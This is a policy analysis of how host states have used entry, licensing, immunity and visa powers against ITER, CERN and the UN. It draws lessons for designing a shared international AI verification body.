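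The regulator made five visits in 2025, the original minimum. On 7 August, its inspectors examined a report on an error in positioning a section of the reactor, checked tests on a cooling pump and toured the site. A week later, the regulator sent the director-general the *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 7 août 2025* (ASNR, 2025). The regulator publishes these letters, which contain observations and requests for correction that ITER answers in writing. In December, the inspectors looked into a suspected fraud that ITER itself had detected in the manufacture of some supports.

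France can presume consent for firefighters to enter during a fire or a similar event that could threaten public safety or needs immediate action. At ESA, officials who enter in an emergency must leave as soon as the agency tells them to, but ITER's agreement has no such rule.

Suppose a police officer wants the emails of an ITER accountant whom she suspects of defrauding a bank in Marseille. Consent is not presumed in this case, so she needs permission from the director-general or a delegate to enter, and the archives are inviolable even if she gets inside. ITER must cooperate with the French authorities to help justice run properly, but it decides whether to let her in. She could arrest the accountant at home, because a private fraud is not an official act and functional immunity does not cover it.

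If the alleged crime was part of the accountant's official work, prosecutors would need a waiver of immunity. The test for granting one is much the same as at ESA, where the director general decides for the staff. At ITER the Council must decide unanimously, so China, Russia or the United States could each block a waiver that France wanted. At a verifier, the same rule would protect an inspector from a host that wanted to prosecute her for an unwelcome finding, but it would also let her own government block a waiver if she had taken bribes.

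The officer's chances would improve if she were investigating a theft of nuclear material. ITER must immediately report any event that may involve a malicious act, and the French authorities check that it follows French rules on nuclear material. If they found an anomaly, they could inspect the site without asking for consent again. The police and the nuclear inspectors would still have different powers, and the agreement does not specify how far either could use the other's access.

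### The power to stop ITER

Article 12 of the annex gives France its strongest power. If the French authorities think ITER has broken the safety rules and ITER disagrees, they tell ITER what corrections they consider necessary and set a deadline. If the two sides find no solution in time, France may impose any protective measure, including, in an emergency, an order to suspend operations. If the risk is serious and imminent, France can skip the notice and the deadline.

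CERN's hosts have an express right only to request a suspension. ITER can take a French order to arbitration, but the two sides would first have to agree on the procedure, and the agreement does not suspend the order while they do. As a safeguard, France has to identify a breach of the listed rules or a serious and imminent risk. An arbitrator could later find that neither existed, but by then a government that only needed to stop the work for a few weeks would have succeeded.

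France could also disrupt ITER through the services it depends on, although Euratom has promised the other members that it will provide them. An annex to the founding treaty requires Euratom to supply land free of charge and connections for water, computer networks and electricity. The power supply must be able to deliver 120 megawatts continuously, even during maintenance on the connection, and up to 500 megawatts in pulses. ESA's agreement with France has no specific guarantee of electricity. According to the ITER Organization, the European Commission chose the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, to provide the support on Euratom's behalf. A French state body therefore runs the services, though Euratom remains responsible if the supply fails.

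ITER relies on the neighbouring CEA to dispose of its industrial wastewater. ITER applied in February 2022 for permission to take in water and release non-radioactive waste during construction, then filed a new application the following year, which the regulator was still reviewing in 2025. ITER also needs the French government to change the installation's legal boundary by decree, and ASNR (2026) records that the ministry sent it a draft only in December 2025. In the meantime, ITER sent 48,600 cubic metres of industrial wastewater to the CEA in 2025, and the CEA's own permits cover its release into the river Durance. These delays have ordinary explanations, including an incomplete first application, but a host could use the same procedures to slow down a facility without issuing an order.

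### Who can leave, and when

France cannot end the arrangement by giving notice. The headquarters agreement lasts as long as the founding treaty, which runs for 35 years from October 2007. After the first ten years, any party "other than the Host Party" may withdraw. China or the United States could have given notice since October 2017, but Euratom, as the host party, cannot, and France is not itself a party. The treaty can end early only if all seven parties agree. Neither text provides for France leaving Euratom, but if it did leave, it would still be bound by the headquarters agreement, which it signed itself.

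A member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost. If it leaves while ITER is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. These rules protect ITER's budget more than they protect its construction, because most members contribute parts that only their own industries may be ready to make.

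The treaty's 35-year term may cause more trouble than its withdrawal rules. The term ends in October 2042, and the last five years, or fewer if France agrees, are reserved for shutting the reactor down. *Machine Assembly ITER Core* (2025), a set of slides on the construction schedule, shows assembly determining the timetable until 2033. That would leave about four years to run a reactor that its members expected to operate for about twenty. The Council can extend the treaty by at most ten years, and must decide unanimously by October 2036. Any member could therefore deny ITER enough time for its main experiments. A verifier with a fixed term would face the same problem, since any rival that no longer wanted to be checked could refuse to renew.

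### The regulator's refusal of 2022

France's nuclear regulator was called ASN until 2025, when it merged with its technical support institute and became ASNR. Its dealings with ITER are the best evidence of how France uses its powers.

The French government authorised the installation by decree on 9 November 2012. A year later, the nuclear regulator, ASN, set technical requirements that included several hold points, which are stages of construction that ITER may not begin without ASN's approval. One covers the assembly of the tokamak inside its cryostat, the large container that keeps the magnets cold. *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022) explains that until ASN releases this hold point, ITER may not weld together the first two of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors in the assembly pit. The vacuum vessel is the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas and serve as the first barrier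 against a radioactive leak. ITER considers welding the sectors irreversible.

ITER applied on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. It refused in a letter of 25 January 2022, *Iter INB no 174* (ASN, 2022), for these reasons:

- ITER planned to produce more neutrons over the reactor's life than its design allowed for.
- Its radiation maps did not show that it could limit people's exposure, partly because they did not properly account for materials that gradually become radioactive.
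- It had not finished designing the radiation shielding, whose weight the building must support.
- It was very uncertain how much radioactive material an accident could release, which affects the ventilation and other safety systems.
- Its model of the building left out recent design changes, some extreme loads and known defects. For example, the concrete slab had separated from some of its earthquake bearings.
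- The first two vessel sectors did not have the right dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that the planned welding and weld checks would work.

ASN advised ITER to carry out a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and then submit a complete new application. It also urged ITER not to make hard-to-reverse changes to the misshapen sectors.

ITER initially treated this as a short delay. Perrier, the head of its safety department, called hold points a normal part of nuclear regulation and described the letter as a request for further clarifications. He hoped to provide key answers by mid-2022. ITER lowered its first sector into the pit that May, which the hold point allowed because the sector could still be removed.

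The hold point has lasted longer than hoped. In 2024, ITER presented a new plan to prove the reactor's safety in stages, using the results of each stage to prepare for the next. ASN considered this appropriate for an experiment, but warned that ITER might build the machine and then be unable to show that the later stages were safe. According to ASNR's report on 2025, ITER still needed authorisation to assemble the vessel at the end of that year and planned to apply again in 2026. The regulator also found that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes.

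ITER has had more success changing one of the rules themselves. Early in the project, it had to treat the vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category designed for fission reactors, where high-pressure water places the greatest strain on the metal. On 14 April 2026, the regulator agreed to exempt the vessel from the French and European rules on pressure equipment. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) explains that the vessel was exempted because electromagnetic forces determine its design, and the pressure of its cooling water matters much less. The exemption may, for example, affect how large a flaw ITER can accept in a weld. As the American Nuclear Society reports in *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, the vessel remains under the regulator's oversight, and ITER now has to propose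 new technical criteria for it.

The exemption shows that a host's regulator can adapt its rules to an unusual facility when the operator makes a good technical case, but it does not release the hold point. ITER's director-general made the issue a priority soon after he took office in 2022, so the exemption took several years even though the host wanted the project to succeed.

### Was the regulator or the hardware to blame?

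Defective parts, not the regulator's refusal, stopped work on the tokamak. In 2022, ITER found that welding had distorted the edges where several vessel sectors were to join, which could have kept its automated welding tools from working. It also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, the silver-coated panels that help keep the magnets at about −269°C. ASN's report on 2023 attributes the halt to these two problems, and ITER removed the sector it had installed in the pit in May 2022.

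Becoulet (2025), in slides on the project's progress, adds that ITER considered welding the sectors in the pit as they were but decided this would be too difficult. The repairs took years. ITER had to add metal to the sectors' edges and machine them back into shape. The ITER Organization's *Vacuum vessel assembly* reports that seven of the nine sets of vessel thermal shields went to India for repair and that a Korean firm was making two extra sets.

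Even if ASN had granted the permission in February 2022, ITER could not have used it, because the sectors did not fit and the cracked shields would have had to come out again. Perrier wrote at the time that the refusal had not affected the schedule. ITER had an interest in saying so, but the regulator's later reports support his claim for the period up to 2025. The refusal may have saved time, because welded sectors are much harder to repair.

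Assembly resumed in April 2025. The ITER Organization's *Strong project execution and the latest big lift* (2025) reports that the second sector was lowered into the pit that June, six weeks early, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* has since reported the sixth. The construction slides give the end of 2027 as the latest date for lowering all nine, with more work to do before welding can start. If ITER is ready to weld and still has no authorisation, any further delay will be due to the licensing process. Most of ASN's objections concerned radiation, shielding and the building, which repairing the sectors does not address.

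Some of the delay also came from the Covid-19 pandemic and ITER's own decisions to change the machine, such as lining the vessel with tungsten instead of toxic beryllium. The regulator's demands may have influenced some of these changes, so the delay cannot be divided exactly among its causes.

The regulator's stated reasons were technical, specific and public, and ITER found defects that confirmed at least one of them. Nothing in the record suggests that France used the hold point to win an advantage over the other members. The members had their own reactor engineers to check the reasons, and France had little to gain from stopping a project on which it had spent heavily. But if the host of a verifier refused a permit just as the verifier was about to report a violation, the host's rivals would have much more reason to doubt its explanation, even if it were true.

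### CERN and ITER compared

CERN has more protection from its hosts' inspectors and regulators, while ITER has more protection from a host that wants to end the agreement. A verifier's members would probably want CERN's rules on entry by staff and visitors and ITER's rules on ending the agreement. They would also want any power to order a shutdown to be as narrow as safety allows.

| Host power | CERN | ITER |
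|---|---|---|
| Enter and read | Officials generally need consent. CERN agrees to an annual programme of safety visits, but the authorities can add more. Rescue services can enter in an emergency. Both hosts also have security clauses. | Consent is automatic for agreed inspections and after the authorities find an anomaly, and France can presume it in a fire. Police on other business must ask. There is no general security clause. |
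| Stop the work | The safety agreement expressly allows the hosts to request a suspension. A host might use its security clause to go further. | France can order a suspension in an emergency, and can do so without notice if a risk is serious and imminent. It also controls construction through licences and hold points. |
| Keep people out | Switzerland must make entry easy for delegates, staff and guests, whatever its relations with their governments. The site also has a French entrance. | Delegates are exempt from immigration restrictions. Staff need no permit if they hold a card that France issues, and visiting researchers share this exemption. For experts, France promises only to do all it can. |
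| End the arrangement | Switzerland can terminate its agreement on two years' notice. | France cannot terminate by notice, and Euratom cannot withdraw. The treaty expires in 2042 unless all members agree to extend it. |

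## When can courts and police reach the facility or its staff?

Swiss courts have interpreted CERN's immunity so broadly that they will not review an arbitration award in a dispute with it. CERN's staff have less protection, and police can arrest most of them for a crime committed outside their official duties without asking CERN's permission.

### The tunnel contractors

In 1983, CERN hired a consortium of five European companies to dig the 27-kilometre ring tunnel that now houses the LHC. The work soon ran into difficulties, and in 1986 the consortium began arbitration, demanding another 430 million Swiss francs. The arbitrators awarded it about 45 million in December 1991. The consortium asked the Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, to annul the award, but in *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992) the court held the appeal inadmissible because CERN was immune.

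Under Swiss law, people can sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings but not over its sovereign acts. The court refused to apply this distinction to CERN because an international organisation's immunity comes from a treaty, and CERN's headquarters agreement makes no exception for commercial contracts. The court added that an organisation, unlike a state, has no territory of its own. It published this reasoning under the German heading *Schiedsgerichtsbarkeit und gerichtliche Immunität einer internationalen Organisation*.

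A state that agrees to arbitrate may give up its immunity from court review of the arbitration. The court held that an organisation that agrees to arbitrate, as CERN had, keeps this immunity unless it waives it, its headquarters agreement provides otherwise, or it accepts arbitration under a national law. CERN had drafted its standard contract to avoid all three exceptions. Under the contract, each dispute goes to three arbitrators, whose award is final. If the parties cannot agree on who should preside, the president of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal makes the choice, rather than a Swiss judge.

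CERN's broad immunity is tolerable because CERN must arrange a way to settle private disputes. The court called this duty the counterpart of immunity. Without it, CERN could refuse to pay for a tunnel and the builders would have no remedy. The duty also benefits CERN, because judges are more willing to turn away claimants who can take their claims elsewhere.

However, no court can correct the arbitrators if they make a serious mistake. In a later case, *Access to court and immunity of CERN under Article 6 ECHR* (2004), the Federal Tribunal acknowledged the criticism of its earlier ruling. The arbitration lawyer Emmanuel Gaillard argued that an organisation that agrees to arbitrate should in good faith accept the court procedures that go with it. The legal scholar Walter Habscheid thought the ruling left CERN's contractors with no legal protection. That seems too strong, since this consortium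 won 45 million francs.

### The reasonable-alternative test

The European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to have a court decide disputes over their civil rights. Immunity restricts that right. *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the leading case on when it may do so. Two British programmers worked for a British company that had placed them at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt. They claimed that German labour law made them ESA employees. The German courts accepted ESA's immunity, and the programmers complained that this denied them a hearing.

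The European court accepted that the immunity had a legitimate aim, which was to let organisations work without interference from individual governments. To decide whether the restriction on access to a court was proportionate to that aim, it asked whether the programmers had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights. They could have gone to ESA's appeals board, which was independent of the agency, so the court found that Germany had not violated the convention. According to *Beer and Regan v Germany and Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (2016), a commentary on this case and a similar one decided the same day, these were the first rulings by an international human rights court on the conflict between organisations' immunity and access to a court.

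The alternative does not have to resemble a national court, and the claimant does not have to win there or even get a decision on every part of the claim, as the rest of the tunnel dispute shows. The first arbitrators had rejected about 28 million francs in subcontractors' costs, mainly because the subcontractors had no contract with CERN and were not parties to the arbitration. The consortium had the subcontractors transfer their claims to it and began a second arbitration. In 1997, the second tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction over these claims, though a majority of its members thought CERN would breach its headquarters agreement if it simply refused to deal with the claims. CERN then refused a third arbitration, and the consortium asked the Swiss government to compel it.

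In *JAAC 68.78* (2004), the Swiss Federal Council declined to take up a consortium's claim against CERN. It reasoned that CERN did not have to arbitrate every claim, because CERN had to be able to protect itself from malicious or unjustified ones. The Council also had wide discretion over whether to take up a Swiss company's claim against an international organisation, as long as it did not act arbitrarily. The Federal Tribunal upheld the decision, finding that two arbitrations had given the consortium enough access to a tribunal.

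The European court agreed in *Eiffage S.A., et autres c. Suisse* (2009), 26 years after the companies signed the contract. They had freely accepted arbitration as the only remedy, and they had presented the subcontractors' costs badly the first time. The court also held that they could not rely on the headquarters agreement, because only Switzerland and CERN are parties to it.

A recent case was also decided in CERN's favor. Several scientists had written a program that CERN used, and in 2003 they assigned their rights in it to CERN and an Italian research institute. CERN kept developing the program after the two institutions stopped collaborating in 2019, and the scientists alleged that this infringed their copyright. They sought arbitration under a clause in the agreement between CERN and the institute. CERN replied that its staff rules applied and that the scientists could go to the International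 Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal.

On 7 July 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court rejected the scientists' case in *B-148/2023*. It applied the test from *Waite and Kennedy* and found that the labour tribunal was a suitable alternative. All the scientists had worked at CERN under contracts that referred to the staff rules, though some were only unpaid "users" of its facilities. They argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over rights they had acquired elsewhere, but the court said they should have let the tribunal decide whether it had jurisdiction. The court also held that no Swiss authority could force CERN to arbitrate. The case has since gone to the Federal Tribunal on appeal.

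The labour tribunal's deadline is 90 days, and CERN's final decision dated from August 2020. By 2025, the scientists could almost certainly no longer go to the tribunal, although their court case failed because that option had been available. The test is whether a claimant had a reasonable alternative to court, so a claimant who chooses the wrong route can end up with nowhere to bring the claim.

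If a shared verifier were in Switzerland, the test would give its members a good reason to set up an independent tribunal before the first dispute. Without one, a Swiss judge might decide that a contractor or dismissed inspector had nowhere else to bring a claim, and might hear the case despite the verifier's immunity. The United States and China are not parties to the European convention, so a verifier's immunity in either country would depend on its own treaty and on local law. In any country, the tribunal would sometimes need secret evidence. If a supplier brought a claim over payment for tamper-proof seals, for instance, the arbitrators might have to examine how someone had defeated the seals, and both rivals would have to trust those arbitrators.

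### The black hole lawsuits

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) wanted a court to stop the machine before it caused harm, not award money afterwards. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) describes their fear that its collisions could create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black holes to evaporate, but the opponents worried that one might survive, grow and consume the Earth.

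CERN was immune in both host states. Opponents in Hawaii therefore sued the US Department of Energy, but in 2008 a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Even if they had won, an American court could at most have ordered the US government to stop supporting the project, not ordered CERN to turn off the beam. Johnson found that no lawsuit had led to a ruling on whether the project was safe, and he did not expect one to.

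Even a judge with jurisdiction would have struggled to decide whether to stop the experiment before trial. Courts usually make that decision by weighing the harm each side would suffer if it lost the ruling, and how likely each side is to win the case. This method doesn't work when the alleged harm is the end of the world. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing seven billion people is an expected loss of seven lives, even without counting future generations, which might seem enough to stop a physics experiment. But the judge would have no reliable way to tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, and anyone could block a project by imagining a large enough disaster. Finding a neutral expert would also be hard. Johnson points out that a physicist who testified might be protecting her career, or might herself be afraid of the black hole.

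The safety argument had also changed over time. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces the public debate back at least to 1999, when another collider was about to start up on Long Island. Physicists then assured people that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energy needed to make a black hole. Within a decade, some physicists hoped the LHC would make black holes, which would be evidence of extra dimensions of space. The safety argument then depended more on black holes evaporating, which nobody had observed. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued that physicists could not rule out a disaster.

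CERN answered its critics with safety reviews, the most important of which appeared in 2008. It relied mainly on astronomy, so it did not need the theory that black holes evaporate to be correct. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, some of them with more collision energy than the LHC can produce. Critics objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it would pass straight through the planet, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Physicists replied that very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, would stop even the fast black holes, and astronomers can see white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

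This is a strong argument, and the LHC has since run for years without incident. But CERN commissioned the review, and most of its authors worked there. The critics could not make CERN defend the review before an outside body with the power to stop the collider.

### Who can review a safety claim?

Several bodies could in principle review a claim that CERN was unsafe, but each had a stake in the project or lacked the power to stop it.

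| Reviewer | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court in a host state | Can hear the case if CERN waives immunity | CERN decides whether to waive |
| A court elsewhere | May be able to order its own government to act | Cannot order CERN to stop |
| Arbitrators | Can decide private-law claims | CERN can refuse a claim it considers unfounded |
| CERN's Council | Can change the research programme, usually by simple majority | Its members paid for the machine |
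| The host governments | Can request a suspension, and may go further for security reasons | They also support the project |
| Outside scientists | Can check the published reasoning | Have no legal power |

Johnson suggests judges could assess how experts reached their conclusion instead of trying to settle the physics. A judge might ask whether the theory is likely to be defective, how often comparable scientific work contains errors, and whether the people vouching for safety were too trusting or had something to lose by disagreeing. These are closer to the questions courts already ask about witnesses. The weakness is that people with an obvious interest in an argument can still be right, as they probably were at CERN.

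A shared verifier would face similar disputes. Suppose China claimed that the verifier's monitoring software had a flaw that could leak model weights to the United States, and refused to run it until someone had reviewed the claim. American and Chinese experts would each have a stake in the answer, and no national court would have jurisdiction. The verifier's members would need to agree in advance on a technical panel with access to the source code, a short deadline and the power to suspend the software. They would also have to decide in advance whether monitoring continued during the review, because if it always stopped, either side could escape monitoring for weeks by alleging a flaw.

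### What immunity covers for staff

Functional immunity protects most staff only in their official work, so a landlord could still sue a CERN engineer for unpaid rent. The most senior officials have broader protection, similar to a diplomat's, which can extend to private matters and to their families. In the *CERN Senior Official Immunity Case* (1964), the separated wife of a senior CERN official claimed immunity when a lawyer tried to collect fees she owed from her matrimonial proceedings. The Cantonal Supervisory Authority of Geneva held that she was entitled to her husband's immunity even though they lived apart. Her immunity had already been waived for the matrimonial case, and the authority held that this waiver covered a demand for payment arising from it. But it suspended enforcement until CERN had decided whether to waive immunity again.

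The debt had nothing to do with particle physics, so functional immunity would not have covered it. The result is hard on the lawyer, but the procedure is useful, because the Swiss authority waited for CERN's decision instead of judging for itself whether a waiver would harm the organisation. The case still depended on the host government, however, because the authority relied on a certificate from the Federal Department of Justice and Police that the official was entitled to immunity. A government hostile to a verifier could refuse to certify an inspector, so the other members would want a staff list that the courts had to accept as proof.

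Tax privileges also have limits. The *CERN Official Taxation Case* (1996) concerned whether a CERN official's tax exemption extended to a surtax on a housing subsidy he received in Switzerland, and whether the purpose of such an exemption limits what it covers.

In 2009, French police arrested Adlène Hicheur, a physicist who worked on a CERN experiment, on suspicion of links to terrorism. Functional immunity would not have prevented the arrest even if he had been a full member of CERN's staff, because the alleged conduct was unrelated to his research.

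Many people at a large laboratory are not its employees. Johnson reports that CERN employed about 2,500 people at the time, while nearly 9,000 physicists officially took part in its experiments. CERN's staff rules treat visiting users as associated members of the personnel, but these internal rules do not give visitors any immunity that the host has not granted. A verifier would probably also borrow engineers from companies and governments, so its treaty would have to specify which of them had immunity.

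### Why host nationals get less protection

Host states often give their own citizens fewer privileges than foreign staff, as Switzerland does on military service for CERN staff. Similarly, under diplomatic law, a diplomat who is a citizen of the host state is normally immune only for official acts. One reason is fairness, since some citizens would otherwise escape duties that others have to perform. The host also has a stronger claim to its own citizens' loyalty, and would not want them to use a job at an international organisation to avoid its courts.

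A host state's power over staff seldom matters much at a physics laboratory. At a verifier in the United States, the US government could most easily pressure the American staff. It could investigate their taxes or threaten a relative's security clearance, and no other government would have standing to protest on their behalf. A Chinese employee could ask her embassy for help, but her own government could put pressure on her family at home, and immunity from American courts would not protect them.

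Foreign staff with only functional immunity would also be vulnerable to false charges. A host that wanted to remove an inspector could accuse her of a private crime, such as assault, and functional immunity would not stop the arrest. The host could also accuse her of espionage for copying a data centre's records, even if the verifier had told her to copy them, and the host and the verifier would disagree about whether the copying was an official act.

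The treaty could give inspectors immunity from arrest during an inspection, as ITER's delegates have while on official business, and let an independent panel decide quickly on requests to waive it. This immunity would sometimes delay the arrest of an inspector who had committed a crime. Functional immunity, which covers official acts, should apply in every member state, including the inspector's own, and continue after the inspector leaves the job. Otherwise, an inspector's government could wait and prosecute her when she came home. The verifier could also require staff from both sides to approve each finding and deletion of records, so that neither government could change the result by pressuring one person. It would then need a way to resolve deadlocks, because a government could still block a finding by pressuring its own citizen to withhold approval.

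## How have host states used their position against an organisation or its members?

The United States, which hosts the United Nations headquarters in New York, has the best-documented record of using its position as host for political ends. Its disputes as host have mostly been about which delegates may reach the UN building, and in several the US government objected to what a delegation had done or wanted something from it. France, by contrast, held up the ITER fusion project for technical reasons that other engineers could check.

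### The duty to let delegates in

The United States' headquarters agreement with the United Nations (1947) forbids American authorities to impede travel to and from the headquarters district, the UN's site in Manhattan. It protects members' representatives, UN officials, experts on UN business, accredited journalists and other people the UN invites. Like Switzerland's promise to CERN, the duty applies regardless of the host's relations with a visitor's government. If these people need visas, the United States must issue them free of charge and as promptly as possible. It also may not require these people to leave because of anything they did in their official capacity.

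Outside these duties, the United States keeps control of its borders. For example, it can limit a delegate's visa to the headquarters and the surrounding area.

The UN Headquarters Agreement has no general security clause like the ones at CERN and ESA. The United States relies instead on a reservation in the joint resolution by which Congress approved the agreement. Section 6 of the resolution preserves the right of the United States to safeguard its own security and to control completely the entry of foreigners into any territory other than the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the routes needed to reach it. This can be read in two ways. If the exception for the district qualifies the whole sentence, Congress reserved no power over access to the headquarters. If it qualifies only the part about entry, the right to safeguard security applies even to delegates travelling to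 the headquarters.

The UN rejected early on the view that the United States could cite security to keep out people whom the headquarters agreement entitled to come. In legal papers prepared for Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld before he met President Eisenhower, it accepted that the United States could confine some visitors to the headquarters area (United Nations, 1953). But it argued that if the United States could cancel visitors' right to come by citing security, it could cancel any other right in the agreement the same way.

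The U.S. Code's *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations* acknowledges an obligation to let people on official UN business enter and leave the country. However, the Toda Peace Institute's *US Bars Palestinian Delegation* notes that another statute gives the government discretion to refuse visas on security grounds, and that American courts generally do not review a consulate's refusal. A delegate with a good claim under the treaty may therefore be unable to get an American court to hear it.

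### The Palestinian mission, 1988

The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had an observer mission in New York because the General Assembly had invited it in 1974 to take part in the Assembly's work. In December 1987, Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which made it illegal to maintain a PLO office in the United States from March 1988. The Act was an attempt to use the host's power to keep people out, though it banned an office rather than stopping travellers at the border.

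Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar believed that closing the mission would breach the headquarters agreement. Section 21 of that agreement, like CERN's agreement with Switzerland, sends such disputes to three arbitrators and has each side name one. The United States did not name its arbitrator, arguing that there was no dispute yet because it had not closed the mission.

On 2 March 1988, the Assembly voted 143 to none to ask the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. The United States did not take part. Nine days later, it told the Secretary-General that the Act required it to close the mission regardless of its obligations under the agreement.

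In *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21*, an advisory opinion of 26 April 1988, the International Court of Justice found unanimously that the United States had to arbitrate. The two sides disagreed about what the agreement required, so there was a dispute, and a government cannot use its own statute to excuse breaking a treaty. The court used an accelerated procedure and answered in under eight weeks, but its opinion still came a month after the Act took effect. The court did not decide whether closing the mission would breach the agreement, because that was a question for the arbitrators.

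The Justice Department had meanwhile asked a federal court in New York to order the mission to close. On 29 June, in *United States v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, Judge Edmund Palmieri refused. Under American law, Congress can override an earlier treaty, but only if it makes that intention clear. The Act applied despite any other "law to the contrary", but it mentioned neither treaties nor the mission. Palmieri therefore held that it did not cover the mission, and the government did not appeal.

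The mission stayed open because a judge in the host's own courts ruled in its favour. The UN's remedy had produced a unanimous opinion, but the arbitrators never met. The court's protection was weak, because Congress could have reversed the ruling by adding a sentence to the Act. The United States faced few consequences beyond a lopsided vote against it and the lost case. Members of a shared verifier could not count on a host's courts to protect them in the same way, least of all in China, where the courts are not independent of the ruling party.

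### Arafat and the move to Geneva

A few months later, the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, applied for a visa to address the Assembly. The State Department refused, citing the PLO's involvement in terrorism. This time the UN did not seek arbitration. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva, where Arafat spoke in December 1988. *US Visas for Ruthless Autocrats to Address UN* (Deen, 2026) suggests that this may have been the first time the Assembly had moved in this way.

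The General Assembly's move to Geneva allowed Arafat to give his speech, and the United States no longer hosted the meeting. The Assembly could move because it needed only a hall, interpreters and a willing second host, and the UN already had large offices in Geneva. A verifier could move in this way only if it already had a second site running.

Moving the meeting also did not settle the legal question. The United States did not concede that it had owed Arafat a visa, and it could refuse a visa again.

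### Palestinian officials in 2025 and 2026

On 29 August 2025, the US State Department announced that it was refusing and revoking visas for members of the Palestine Liberation Organization and officials of the Palestinian Authority, which administers parts of the West Bank. According to UN News' *UN backs Abbas video address after US visa refusal* (2025), the department cited national security and accused them of breaking past commitments and undermining the prospects for peace. The UN General Assembly then agreed to let the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, speak by video.

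A year later, the United States again denied visas to the Palestinian delegation. The Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation to attend the UN* (2026) gives the administration's reasons, which included payments to the families of prisoners convicted of attacks on Israelis and the Palestinian Authority's legal action against Israel at the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court. The International Court of Justice is part of the UN, so the United States was keeping a delegation out of one UN body partly because of legal action at another.

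After the United States refused Abbas a visa for the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, the Assembly voted 152 to 3 to let him appear by video again (Gulf Times, *UN chief 'deeply regrets' US visa refusal to Abbas for annual meeting*, 2026). The resolution called on Washington to reverse its decision (WAFA, the Palestinian news agency, *152 countries reject US decision to bar Palestinian delegation*, 2026). The European Union also asked the United States to reconsider, in a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS, *UNGA81/Palestine*). Abbas still did not get a visa, though Palestinian diplomats already accredited in New York could attend.

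Video solved the immediate problem much more easily than a move to Geneva, but it also reduced the consequences of the refusal for the United States, which kept the meeting. It replaced only the speech, and Abbas could not meet other leaders in the corridors, where much of the week's diplomacy takes place. Video would be an even poorer substitute at a verifier, because an inspector who suspects that someone has tampered with a chip needs to examine it herself.

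### Russia and Iran

On 26 May 2026, China chaired a high-level Security Council meeting about upholding the UN Charter. PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* (2026) reports that the United States refused visas to two scheduled speakers, Russian deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov and Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi, and that neither attended. Russia's ambassador called this a breach of the headquarters agreement and a sign of disrespect for China. A UN spokesman said he expected the host to issue visas to everyone who needed to attend.

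A State Department official denied that the United States prevented Araghchi from travelling, according to News Times' *Russia says US did not grant visa for official* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry had blamed "visa issues", which could mean a refusal, a delay or conditions that Iran would not accept.

In September, the United States let an Iranian delegation that included President Masoud Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi attend the UN General Assembly, although the two countries had been at war for months, after American and Israeli strikes in February. The State Department said the core of the delegation could attend because of American obligations as host, according to Карымова's *США выдали визы делегации Ирана для участия в Генассамблее ООН* (2026). The United States restricted the Iranians' movements and barred them from buying luxury goods. It also refused visas to some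 of Pezeshkian's staff, including his communications team, according to Iranian state media cited in AFP's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026).

Araghchi held the same office and had the same treaty rights in both months, so the difference must have come from American policy or from how the two governments handled the paperwork.

### Visas as bargaining chips

In two other cases in 2026, the United States used visas to demand something specific. In one, the Palestinian ambassador to the UN, Riyad Mansour, was running for vice-president of the General Assembly. In May, NPR (2026) obtained a State Department cable that told American diplomats in Jerusalem to press Palestinian officials over his candidacy. If he did not withdraw, the United States would revoke the visas of the whole Palestinian delegation to the UN. According to The Jerusalem Post, the cable said his bid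 "fuels tensions" and could undermine President Trump's plan for Gaza. Reuters' *Trump administration pressures Palestinian UN envoy* reports that American lobbying had already led Mansour to drop a bid for the Assembly's presidency in February, and that Washington worried he might still preside over some sessions as a vice-president.

Mansour withdrew, and Lebanon's ambassador took his place, according to Middle East Eye's *Palestinian UN ambassador withdraws General Assembly vice presidency bid after US pressure*. The United States had changed who would hold a General Assembly office without refusing a visa. The threat was legally weak because running for office in the Assembly is official work, and the agreement protects people from being made to leave for doing it. But a legal challenge could have taken months, during which the Palestinians might have had no delegation in New York.

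The United States failed in its second demand, which it made of Sudan's army chief and de facto head of state, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. He planned to address the Assembly in September, and the United States made his attendance depend on his accepting a 90-day ceasefire in Sudan's civil war, according to Reuters' *US ties Sudanese army leader’s UN visa to ceasefire plan, sources say* (2026). The UN Secretariat raised the matter with the American authorities without success, according to Massoud's *Sudan’s Al Burhan not granted US visa to attend UN* (2026). Burhan told a crowd in Khartoum that he did not want a visa to any country, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). AllAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that his foreign minister spoke in his place and asked the UN to document the incident and uphold the 1947 agreement.

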